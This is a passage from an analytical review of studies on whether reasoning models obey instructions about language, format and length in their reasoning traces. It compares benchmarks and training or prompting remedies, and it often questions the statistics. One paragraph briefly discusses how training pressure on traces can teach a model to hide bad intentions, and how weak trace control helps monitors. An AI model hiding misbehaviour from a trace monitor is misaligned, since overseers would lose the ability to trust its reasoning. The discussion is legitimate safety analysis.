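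| Model | Correlation | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the first two models' correlations do. After the adjustment, the threshold rises to 0.95, and only GPT-OSS-20B's correlation exceeds it.

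All six correlations are positive, but they are not six independent tests because the models answered the same questions with the same instructions. Each source has only about ten questions for each type of instruction. If an easy source happened to get a few extra language instructions, every model's compliance on it would probably rise. Unfinished traces could also create a correlation, because they can lower both accuracy and compliance.

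*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen et al., 2025) provides better evidence because it uses the same kind of instruction with easy and hard questions. The researchers asked six models to reason in each of 11 languages. All six used the requested language more often on primary-school maths than on AIME problems. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the "forced" columns, the researchers began the model's trace with a sentence in the requested language.

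| Questions | Language followed | Correct | Language followed, forced | Correct, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths | 94.0% | 70.2% | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 42.3% | 40.3% | 96.6% | 33.4% |
| AIME | 46.3% | 25.5% | 97.9% | 17.0% |

Forcing models to reason in a particular language nearly always worked, but it lowered accuracy on the harder questions. A user who wants to read the reasoning in their own language may therefore get worse answers.

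On AIME problems, this model almost always reasoned in English when the prompt asked for French, and mostly in Chinese when it asked for Japanese. Qi, Chen and colleagues saw the same problem with French in the full DeepSeek-R1. This is hard to reconcile with R1's perfect language score in ReasonIF, where 11 of the 52 instructions asked for French. The two studies used different prompts and questions, and perhaps different versions of R1, so the perfect score may not hold in other settings.

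### A second attempt and fine-tuning

Kwon and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, when a model's trace broke the instruction, they told the model, showed it the trace and asked the question again. Compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, but every model stayed below 45%.

Some of this gain is luck, since a retry gives each failure another chance. Luck can explain at most 13 points, because a model that complies 15.6% of the time would pass about 15.6% of the 84.4% of prompts it had failed. The second prompt must therefore have helped, but perhaps not by making the models better at following instructions. The gain was especially large for word limits, and Kwon and colleagues note that models often reason less on the second attempt, when they are reviewing earlier work. Shorter reasoning can meet a word limit even if the model is not following the instruction.

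The second remedy was to fine-tune GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces, rewritten to follow the instructions. Simple rules handled instructions about capitals, JSON, commas and disclaimers, and GPT-4o rewrote the traces with a language or length instruction.

| Training examples | Compliance in the trace | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
| 953 | 44% | 68% |

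With 300 questions, a 4-point loss in accuracy could easily be chance, but a 9-point loss probably isn't. Training on the first 238 examples raised compliance with instructions on capitals from zero to 35% and on JSON from zero to 9%, but lowered it on word limits. With all 953 examples, compliance on word limits rose to 38%, above its starting level. Kwon and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to overfitting, because the training questions were quite different from those in the benchmark.

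### Whether training explains the gap

Kwon and colleagues suggest that models ignore these instructions because reinforcement learning rewards correct results and puts little weight on the trace. Two of the six models, both GPT-OSS, clearly fit this explanation. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI put no direct training pressure on their traces, partly because such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) finds the same gap between trace and answer in closed models and treats it as good for monitoring, because a model with little control over its trace is less able to conceal misbehaviour there.

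DeepSeek did reward one aspect of the trace's form, the consistency of its language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with a smaller model, consistency declined during training without this reward and remained stable with it, though coding performance was slightly worse. The reward may have contributed to R1's high language score in ReasonIF, although keeping to one language differs from switching to the language a user requests.

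*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation directly by rewarding Qwen3-32B for following instructions in its reasoning trace. The model's ReasonIF score rose from 13% to 64%. Compliance reached 100% for instructions about language and 97% for those about commas, but stayed at zero for JSON. The training used GRPO, which cannot reinforce JSON if none of the model's attempts at a prompt use it. The same reward raised the score of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni only from 8% to 13%.

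Yakovleva and colleagues then tried correcting the traces. A program or GPT-5 finds the first place where a trace breaks the instruction and replaces a few characters or words, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until the trace complies. For example, if the trace should be in Chinese, changing its first few words may be enough to make the model continue in Chinese. Training then concentrates on the replaced tokens, with a penalty that keeps the rest of the model's reasoning close to the original.

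The table compares this with other ways of training Qwen3-32B. The last column shows accuracy on olympiad-level maths problems given without any instruction about the reasoning.

| Training | ReasonIF | New types of instruction | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Imitating its own corrected traces in full | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Reward for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
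| Corrections only, fixed set | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, updated during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

With updated corrections, Nemotron also reached 96%. Both models could learn to control their traces, which is strong evidence that the low scores come from a lack of suitable training. But Qwen3 scored much lower on new types of instruction, such as dividing the reasoning into labelled sections, so part of the improvement is specific to what it practised. The maths problems came without instructions to reason in capitals or JSON, so the maths scores don't show how accurate the model is while doing so.

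Training a model to follow instructions in its reasoning trace can also make its answers worse. Puerto and colleagues fine-tuned six models on traces rewritten to follow instructions about format, style or type of reasoning, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein. The version of Qwen3-8B that complied best in the trace met 76% of IFEval's constraints there, up from 39%, but its compliance in the answer fell from 87% to 47%. Switching to a second set of fine-tuned weights at the end of the trace brought compliance in the answer back to 86%. Even with the switch, the model solved only 23% of the MathIF problems in their test, compared with 41% before training.

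The same method greatly improved privacy in some models, although the training examples contained no instructions about privacy. The privacy score measures how often a model avoids leaking protected information in the trace or the answer. On a test with secret passwords, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 41% to 93%, but the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 42% to 23%.

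## Remedies that leave the model unchanged

Step-by-step prompting usually lowers compliance, so the simplest remedy is to leave it out. Li and colleagues tested four ways to recover the lost compliance without retraining the model, but on IFEval all four did worse on average than direct answers. A trained classifier that decides when the model should reason came closest, averaging 0.7 points below. Self-reflection, in which the model checks its answer and rewrites it if necessary, averaged 1.5 points below but beat direct answers in half of the models. When a program can check a constraint, testing each output and prompting the model again if it fails is probably more dependable than any of the four.

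### Four methods against a direct answer

Li and colleagues judge each method by how much it improves on the model's score with step-by-step reasoning. But a user can always skip the reasoning, so a method is worth using only if it also scores higher than answering directly. The table shows IFEval scores for ten of the 14 models.

| Model | Direct | Reasoned | Examples in prompt | Self-reflection | Model chooses | Classifier |
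|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
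| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |

The classifier achieved one of its two largest gains on Llama-3-8B, raising the score from 59.0 to 69.7, but this is still below the 75.2 the model scores when it answers directly. Self-reflection raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.7 to 74.3, well above its direct score of 63.6.

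The next table averages the changes over all 14 models on IFEval and over ten models on ComplexBench.

| Method | IFEval, against reasoned | IFEval, against direct | Models above direct on IFEval | ComplexBench, against direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | – | −5.6 | 1 of 14 | −3.9 |
| Examples in prompt | −8.4 | −14.0 | 2 of 14 | −4.3 |
| Self-reflection | +4.1 | −1.5 | 7 of 14 | −5.5 |
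| Model chooses | −0.6 | −6.2 | 1 of 14 | 0.0 |
| Classifier | +4.9 | −0.7 | 3 of 14 | 0.0 |

### Corrected examples in the prompt

For the first method, Li and colleagues took cases where reasoning had caused a failure to follow instructions, and corrected the reasoning and the answer by hand. They added four corrected examples to each IFEval prompt and three to each ComplexBench prompt. This needs no extra call to the model but makes every prompt longer.

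The results on IFEval were poor, and some were very poor. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 85.6 with a direct answer to 44.5. Li and colleagues attribute the results to using few examples, drawn from only a few models' outputs. That could explain a small gain, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of 41 points.

The layout of the prompt may be a better explanation. The user's instruction comes before the examples, so the last complete request the model reads is from an example rather than the user. The same layout did not lower Llama-3.1-70B's score on ComplexBench, which was 66.8 both with the examples and with a direct answer. However, ComplexBench's scoring penalizes stray text less, including text copied from the examples. Putting the examples before the instruction would be an easy way to test this explanation.

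### A second pass of self-reflection

In self-reflection, the model first reasons and answers as usual. It then receives a second request with the instruction, its reasoning and its answer, and checks whether the answer meets every constraint. If it replies "Yes", it repeats the answer unchanged; otherwise it writes a new one. The method needs two full responses to every prompt.

Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, scored higher on IFEval than they did when answering directly. Some weak models did much worse, such as Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 34.9, compared with 40.7 after reasoning alone and 49.0 with a direct answer. Li and colleagues suggest that such models cannot criticise their own work. However, size does not reliably predict the effect, since the 1.5B distilled model gained 3.2 points over its direct score while Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 5.2.

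On ComplexBench, 10 of the 14 models scored even lower with self-reflection than with reasoning alone. All ten models in the average above fell below their direct scores, with DeepSeek-V3 dropping from 71.2 to 65.2. One likely reason is that a rewrite can fix one constraint and break another, especially when an instruction has many connected parts. ComplexBench's scoring rules then increase the loss, because a model that fails one constraint also loses the points that depend on it.

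Self-reflection also can't fix an error that the model doesn't notice. Yakovleva and colleagues trained a model to draft an answer, review it against the constraint and revise it. The model missed most violations, though it often corrected the ones it found. Counting the words in a finished text takes the same skill as writing to a word limit, so a model that fails at one may well fail at the other.

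Li and colleagues only had models check answers written after reasoning. They did not test checks of answers written without reasoning, which would take less compute and usually start from a better draft. It is therefore unclear whether the first round of reasoning contributes to the gains.

### Choosing whether to reason

The other two methods try to use reasoning only where it helps. In the first, the model reads the instruction and replies "YES" or "NO" to whether reasoning would help it satisfy the constraints. It then reasons before answering only if it replied "YES". The extra call adds little computation because the reply is one word.

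Li and colleagues found that models were bad at deciding when to reason on IFEval. The models recognised most of the cases in which reasoning helped but also chose it in many where it didn't. Three Llama models scored exactly the same as when they reasoned on every prompt, so they probably always replied "YES" when asked whether to reason. Mixtral scored 33.1, about 20 points below its scores with and without reasoning. A method that only picks between two answers could fall that far only by picking the worse one almost every time, so a fault in the run seems more likely.

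On ComplexBench, the same method scored within a point of answering directly for all ten models. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 36.2 when it chose whether to reason, 36.0 when it always answered directly and 26.0 when it always reasoned. The models must have answered directly in most cases or chosen very well. Never reasoning would have worked about as well.

The fourth method uses a trained classifier, rather than the model itself, to determine when to reason. Li and colleagues ran each model with and without reasoning on half of a benchmark and labelled each instruction by whether the reasoned answer satisfied more constraints. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the label from the instruction and tested the classifier on the other half. This leaves the original model unchanged, but every new model needs its own labelled data and classifier.

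The classifiers predicted between 75% and 92% of the labels correctly on held-out data, but reasoning may help on so few prompts that always predicting "no" would be just as accurate. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, turning thinking on changed a failure into a success on only 5% to 13% of prompts, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% to 95% of the time. The accuracy figures are also imprecise, since IFEval's held-out data had about 27 prompts.

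Llama-3-8B shows how a classifier can do worse than a constant "no". Its score of 69.7 is what one would expect from sending a random third of the prompts to reasoning:

75.2 − 0.34 × (75.2 − 59.0) ≈ 69.7.

The classifier did better with Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 5.2 points over its direct score. But the training and test halves share the same 25 types of constraint, and Li and colleagues did not test a classifier on a different benchmark. A user's own instructions may be quite different from those in either half.

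Both selective methods can only return answers that the model would have given anyway, so their best possible score is the share of prompts that pass in at least one mode. In Senthil Kumar's figures, that maximum is 5 to 8 points above the score with thinking always off for Qwen3, and 10 to 13 points above it for Hunyuan. Some of that difference is due to chance, which no classifier could predict from the instruction.

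A simple rule would be to switch thinking on for Planning constraints and off for the rest. Planning constraints make up about 20% of IFEval, so the rule would raise the share of constraints met by roughly

0.20 × 5.3 ≈ 1.1 points for Qwen3 and 0.20 × 15.7 ≈ 3.1 points for Hunyuan,

compared with leaving thinking off throughout. Selection in these tests mostly avoided harm and added little. Self-reflection can produce a compliant answer that neither mode gave, but it can also ruin a good one.

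For simple instructions, Li and colleagues recommend self-reflection or a classifier that decides whether the model should reason. For complex ones, they recommend letting either the classifier or the model itself decide. The case for most of these recommendations is weak when the methods are compared with answering directly. On ComplexBench, an ordinary model does just as well without any of them.

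### Adding constraints that link the others

A model may also fail because two constraints pull against each other, as when a user wants a detailed explanation in under 200 words. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, rewrite the instruction before the model answers it. Their method, CRGC, needs no training and has four steps:

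1. GPT-4o splits the instruction into separate constraints.
2. The model writes 11 drafts, and a second model or a program scores each draft on each constraint. The scores show how often meeting one constraint goes with failing another.
3. An algorithm links the task to every constraint by the tree of connections with the lowest total conflict.
4. A language model writes a "bridge constraint" for each link in the tree that shows a conflict or no relationship. The user's instruction, with the bridges added, then goes to the model.

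The cost of the link from constraint i to constraint j is

[average score on j − average score on j in drafts that meet i] / average score on j.

Suppose the drafts average 0.8 for detail, but those under 200 words average only 0.5. The relative drop is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.375. This exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so the two constraints count as conflicting. A bridge might then be an instruction to use short sections with bullet points for the main details. If the relative drop is between −0.3 and 0.3, the constraints count as independent, and the bridge combines them so that the model doesn't overlook either.

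The formula is undefined if no draft meets constraint j, which is when a remedy is most needed. With only 11 drafts, many of the averages must also be rough.

The table shows the share of constraints that GPT-4o satisfied with each method. DeCRIM is an earlier method that checks a draft against each constraint and revises it over several rounds.

| Method | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.9 | 66.7 |
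| Step by step | 82.7 | 71.5 |
| Self-reflection | 84.5 | 73.2 |
| DeCRIM | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| CRGC | 88.7 | 78.6 |

CRGC scored 10 to 11 points higher than direct answers on IFEval in all six models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Its advantage was largest for conflicting constraints, where GPT-4o's compliance rose from 63.5% to 85.6%. Without the bridges, CRGC scored 84.5 on IFEval, the same as self-reflection.

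These results contradict Li and colleagues, because step-by-step prompting raised compliance in every model and self-reflection helped on ComplexBench. Differences in scoring may explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues report a separate IFEval score with partial credit, which is 82.5 for GPT-4o's direct answers. IFEval's own checks are pass or fail, so the scores with and without partial credit would be equal if only those checks counted. Zhao and colleagues' scores therefore probably include requirements that a language model extracted and graded, and reasoning may help more with those.

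A mislabeled showcase example also reduces confidence in the gains. The task is to write exactly 100 words on photosynthesis. Zhao and colleagues mark the CRGC answer as exactly 100 words long, but it has about 79. They mark the ordinary answer as too long, but it has about 97.

The 24.5% average overhead that Zhao and colleagues report is also hard to accept, because 11 drafts need roughly 11 times as much text as one answer. The figure presumably leaves out the drafts. A user who can generate and score 11 drafts could also just keep the best one, but the comparison doesn't include that option.

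### Effort settings and outside checks

Users of many current models have to choose whether to use reasoning and how much. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on mathematics, science and programming tasks. When the models chose their own effort level from the task description, they did not consistently do better than random choice. Older models made similarly poor choices on IFEval.

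A simpler policy worked better. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the first result failed an outside check. For every model and benchmark, this policy succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort. On a set of computer terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. Part of this advantage comes from allowing a second attempt, which the always-highest policy did not have. A fairer comparison would allow two attempts at the highest effort, with the same check between them.

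The model's own check was less reliable than an outside check. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the evaluator rejected the output. The same model passed the task at low effort.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *HRBench* about letting models choose how much to reason. Prompting Qwen3.5-9B to set its own effort raised average accuracy by 6.7 points over constant thinking and used 24% fewer tokens. The model could adjust its effort as it worked, which may be easier than predicting the effort needed from a description. *When2Think* (2026) instead trains a model to decide when and how much to reason, and the trained model chose to think on every AIME problem.

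All three studies measure task success and cost rather than compliance with constraints. Still, checking and retrying should suit formatting rules well, because it needs a reliable outside check, which is hard to get for most tasks but easy to write for a word limit or a ban on commas.

### Matching the remedy to the constraint

Thinking mode is the better starting point for constraints on word counts, letter counts or the layout of a whole text. A program should then do the counting, and if the output fails, the user can send back the actual count instead of asking the model to check itself. This may take several rounds when constraints conflict. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, methods simpler than CRGC took an average of 4.8 rounds to satisfy every constraint, even when the feedback named the broken ones.

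Turning thinking off is the better default when a simple piece of writing needs exact wording or punctuation, such as a letter without commas. Often the user can also use a few lines of code instead of the model to convert text to lowercase, put it in quotation marks or add a required closing phrase, and the code will do this correctly every time.

Switching thinking off is a bad idea if the task needs reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the 2024 AIME problems with thinking on and 24% with it off. Even with thinking off, its responses averaged 4,062 tokens, so they could still break the required format. It is safer to keep thinking on and apply the format in a second request, or to repeat the constraint just before the answer if the software allows it.

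When constraints conflict, the user can write the bridge by hand, for instance by saying which details to drop if space runs out. In Zhao and colleagues' test, handwritten bridges scored 87.0 on IFEval, close to the 88.7 for automatic bridges, which need 11 drafts.

The advice on thinking modes comes mainly from tests of Qwen3 and Hunyuan, so users of other models should run their own prompts in both modes and count failures separately for each type of constraint. If switching modes changes the result on 15% of prompts, they need about 160 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as Qwen3's 8.5 points on Precision constraints.

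## Training models to reason about their instructions

Training can make a reasoning model follow instructions much better, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. Three recent methods raised the IFEval score of the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by 8 to 11 points. Its maths score fell by about 6 points with one method and 2 with another, and rose by 4 with the third. None of the three studies trained a comparison model in the same way but without a reasoning trace, so extra practice with constraints could explain much of the improvement.

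### Reasoning that only restates the request

Reasoning should help most when the model uses it to carry out part of the task, such as counting words or testing a sentence against a rule. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* that ordinary models told to think step by step mostly paraphrase the request. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning averaged only 80 tokens.

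*Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same habit in reasoning models and calls it "lazy reasoning". In one example, translated from Chinese, the user asked for a ten-sentence article about the sounds of a city at night, with "light" or "lights" as the third word of the fourth sentence. Qwen3-32B listed the requirements in its trace, noted that it should check them, and then answered without first drafting or checking a sentence. After training, the model tried "under the neon lights", counted the words, found that "neon" was third, and changed the opening to "Under neon lights".

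Qin and colleagues argue that only deep reasoning improves compliance. They compared average scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks with and without reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (prompted to reason) | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.8 | 86.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.8 | 84.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 65.7 |

The last three are reasoning models, and all of them did better with their usual trace than with the empty one Qin and colleagues inserted to make them answer directly. Unlike Qwen3, these models have no thinking mode to switch off, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar empty trace rather than from the lack of reasoning. R1's IFEval score is 89.65 in both rows, so either reasoning made no difference to R1 on simple constraints or the table repeats one figure by mistake.

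### RAIF: rewards for compliance and a filter for bad reasoning

Qin and colleagues' method, RAIF, trains a model to reason more thoroughly about complex instructions. It has four parts:

1. Language models add constraints to ordinary user requests, along with a program or a set of yes/no questions to check them. After quality checks, 13,000 instructions remain, each with a reference response from DeepSeek-R1. An equal number of maths problems from DeepScaleR joins them.
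2. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO reinforces the better ones. A response earns +1 for marking off its reasoning correctly and −1 otherwise. It also earns +2 for meeting every constraint, partial credit for meeting some, and −2 for meeting none.
3. A filter drops prompts on which reasoning clearly made the responses worse.
4. The model also learns to imitate R1's reasoning and answers, which keeps it from writing awkward text just to satisfy the constraints.

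A smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers the yes/no questions during training. Qin and colleagues checked its answers for 60 responses against hand labels and found that 68.8% were correct.

For the filter, the model also answers each prompt without reasoning. The prompt stays in training if

best reward with reasoning ≥ worst reward without reasoning.

This is a lenient rule. Suppose two reasoned responses earn 0.5 and −2 for compliance, while two direct responses earn 2 and 0.5. Reasoning has made the responses worse, but the filter keeps the prompt because the best reasoned response ties with the worst direct one. The filter therefore can't guarantee, as Qin and colleagues say it does, that every chain of thought it keeps is causally linked to better compliance.

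The table shows how the parts affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval scores here are prompt-level and loose.

| Training | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| None, prompted to reason | 69.5 | 68.3 |
| Maths problems only | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Maths and instructions, rewards only | 63.6 | 67.9 |
| With the filter | 66.7 | 71.2 |
| With imitation of R1 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
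| With the filter and imitation | 70.1 | 73.4 |

The full method beats the untrained model's direct answers by less than a point on average and does worse on IFEval. Imitation seems to have helped more than the filter. The filter's added benefit is hard to judge because the scores of the models in the last two rows differ by at most 0.01 points on five of the seven benchmarks, and two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so closely.

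Training on maths alone recovered nearly all the compliance lost to step-by-step prompting, even though it rewarded only correct results and proper use of markers. More than half of this gain comes from FB-Bench, which tests how models respond to user feedback. In the MathIF experiments, similar training reduced compliance in Qwen2.5-7B, but that was a base model with no earlier instruction training.

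Under strict scoring, the trained 7B model's IFEval score fell from 71.0 to 56.2. The 14-point gap between the model's strict and loose scores suggests that many responses contained a stray line or formatting marks around otherwise compliant text.

More reasoning didn't always lead to compliance either. Qin and colleagues print a randomly chosen response from this model to a request for a summary with no commas. The reasoning trace contains four mentions of the ban and a plan to check the answer. The answer still has many commas, including one in the closing statement that the summary avoids them.

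RAIF helped small models more. It raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score from 50.6 to 62.4. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions and R1's responses raised the average to 59.7, and the fine-tuned model scored 65.6 on IFEval, compared with 44.9 for the RAIF model.

### Light-IF: drafting and checking before the answer

Wang and colleagues tried to train models to draft parts of the answer in the reasoning trace (previewing) and check them against the constraints. They expanded about 900 prompts to 10,000 and paired each with five different sets of constraints. They discarded any resulting prompt that a model failed in all ten attempts, which left about 20,000.

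The first round of training rewards both compliance and length. If R is the compliance score and L is the length of the response, the length reward is

2 × R × γ(L) if R is at least 0.2, and −γ(L) if R is lower,

where γ(L) rises smoothly from 0 for an empty response to 1 at the maximum length. Responses that reach the maximum get −2. At half the maximum length, γ is 0.5, so a response with R = 1 gains 1 point and a response with R = 0.1 loses 0.5.

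Wang and colleagues report that length, compliance, previewing and checking all increased during this round. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning caused the improvement, because longer compliant responses received a higher reward.

Next, the researchers collected 2,000 compliant responses with at least 1,000 tokens of reasoning, favouring the longest, and fine-tuned the original model on them. For their main models, they added responses from DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.6. A final round of reinforcement learning gave 0.02 to 0.20 points for each constraint met and 1 more for meeting them all. Partial credit matters because early in training a model rarely meets every constraint, so a reward only for complete success would seldom give it anything to learn from.

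Both later stages also control entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …]

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. Training tends to lower entropy. If entropy falls too far, the model writes nearly the same response every time, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

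During fine-tuning, Light-IF therefore skips a fifth of the tokens. It gives each token in the example a score of

−ln p(token) − 0.8 × H

and trains only on the 80% with the highest scores. These are mostly tokens the model did not expect, at points where it was fairly sure of something else. Many of them begin a draft or a check. During reinforcement learning, Light-IF adds a reward for entropy at the tokens where training would otherwise reduce it most.

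The next table shows the effect on Qwen3-1.7B, with strict prompt-level scores for IFEval. The last row gives results from before a final round on harder prompts.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning with entropy control | 78.4 | 32.8 |
| The same, then ordinary GRPO | 77.6 | 32.3 |
| The same, then GRPO with entropy control | 84.5 | 34.4 |

Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples produced more than half of the improvement. Ordinary GRPO added no further improvement, so the entropy control seems to matter, although its advantage on IFBench is small.

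The full method also worked on a larger model, raising Qwen3-32B from 83.4 to 91.7 on IFEval and from 36.4 to 56.5 on IFBench. The baselines are within three points of the IFEval scores Alibaba reported, so an unusually weak starting score can't explain the gain. The method is also cheap, costing about $342 for the 1.7B model and $2,800 for the 32B model.

The larger model's gain on IFBench is the best evidence in any of these studies that such training transfers to new instructions. IFBench uses constraint types that Light-IF did not train on, and all the reinforcement learning was in Chinese while the benchmark is in English. The improvement was much smaller on CFBench, where Qwen3-32B rose from 82 to 85. CFBench uses a language model to judge constraints such as tone and style as well as format. Light-IF trains only on constraints that a program can check, which may be why it helps less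 with the others.

### A reward built from the model's own responses

A program can't check whether a text suits high-school students, so RAIF uses a language model as a judge. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) replaces that judge with a small classifier that needs no labels from people or stronger models.

They start with 3,000 requests and ask GPT-4o to write five constraints for each. They then build five versions of every request, the first with one constraint, the second with two, and so on. Suppose the third version adds "write in the style of Shakespeare". A response to the third version probably follows that constraint, while a response to the second probably doesn't. The classifier learns from such pairs to estimate how likely a response is to meet a constraint.

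These labels record the prompt's instructions rather than whether the response followed them, but they agreed closely with human judgements when Ren and colleagues checked them. The finished classifier was less reliable. Its rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.61 with human rankings, compared with 0.73 for QwQ-32B as a judge, but it took 0.3 seconds per group of responses, while QwQ-32B took 35.7.

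The reward for a response is the average of its scores on each constraint. If a response passes one program check, fails another and gets 0.8 for style from the classifier, its reward is (1 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. Training also includes about 4,500 maths problems and 1,900 science questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Training that started with one constraint raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval and from 55.2 to 60.7 on ComplexBench. When Ren and colleagues trained only on the versions with all the constraints, the model reached 67.7 on IFEval. Like partial credit in Light-IF, starting with one constraint probably helps because the model succeeds often enough to learn.

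Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not normally write a long reasoning trace. They first fine-tuned it to imitate examples of careful reasoning about constraints, using a prompt that called for drafting and checking. This step alone lowered its IFEval score slightly, from 73.9 to 72.3. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the result of the reasoning, then raised the score to 83.9.

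Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B both became more compliant during reinforcement learning, but the improvements did not always require longer reasoning. Qwen2.5's responses became longer, while those of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first lengthened and then shortened.

The results for the 7B model mostly support the title's claim to go beyond a trade-off between reasoning and compliance. The model's average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0. Its AIME scores fell from 51.2 to 49.9 on the 2024 problems and from 38.7 to 36.0 on the 2025 problems, but drops of this size could be due to chance. Another model, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gained 7.4 points on IFEval but fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality.

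### RAIN-Merging: combining two models

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) transfers the effects of instruction tuning to a reasoning model without training it further. The method subtracts a base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version, then adds a modified version of the difference to the reasoning model's weights.

Adding an instruction-tuned model's whole weight change to a reasoning model can interfere with the reasoning trace. The instruction-tuned model writes only an answer, so the combined model may fail to end its reasoning. Simple addition left 6.4% of IFEval responses without an end marker. RAIN-Merging reduced this to zero by removing the parts of the weight change that would affect the model at the trace markers.

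For example, suppose part of the model computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ from two inputs, and the inputs at a trace marker are h = (1, 0). Changing the weights by (0.3, 0.5) would change the output there by 0.3. RAIN-Merging replaces this change with (0, 0.5), which has no effect at the marker but still affects the output when h₂ is not zero. It calculates these corrections for the full model from 150 examples of reasoning.

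The second step scales the remaining change separately for each attention head. Let a be the head's average attention to the instruction from answer tokens that the instruction governs, and let u be its average attention to the instruction from unrelated tokens. The scale is

(a − ρu) / (1 + u),

with upper and lower limits, where ρ sets the penalty for misplaced attention. Huang and colleagues estimate a and u from 365 responses to IFEval prompts. Average attention is an uncertain guide to a constraint's influence, but this step did raise average compliance by 1.5 points across four benchmarks.

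Merging raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's IFEval score from 55.5 to 63.2. Fine-tuning on the same calibration data raised it to 62.5 but lowered the model's maths score by 2.2 points and took six times as long as merging. With 32B models, merging added only 0.7 points on IFEval.

Huang and colleagues also tested the 7B models on MathIF and counted the responses that were both correct and fully compliant. The last column shows the share of such responses we would expect if correctness and compliance were unrelated.

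| Model | Compliant | Correct | Both | Both (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.8% | 41.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9% | 53.8% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Merged model | 35.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% | 19.2% |

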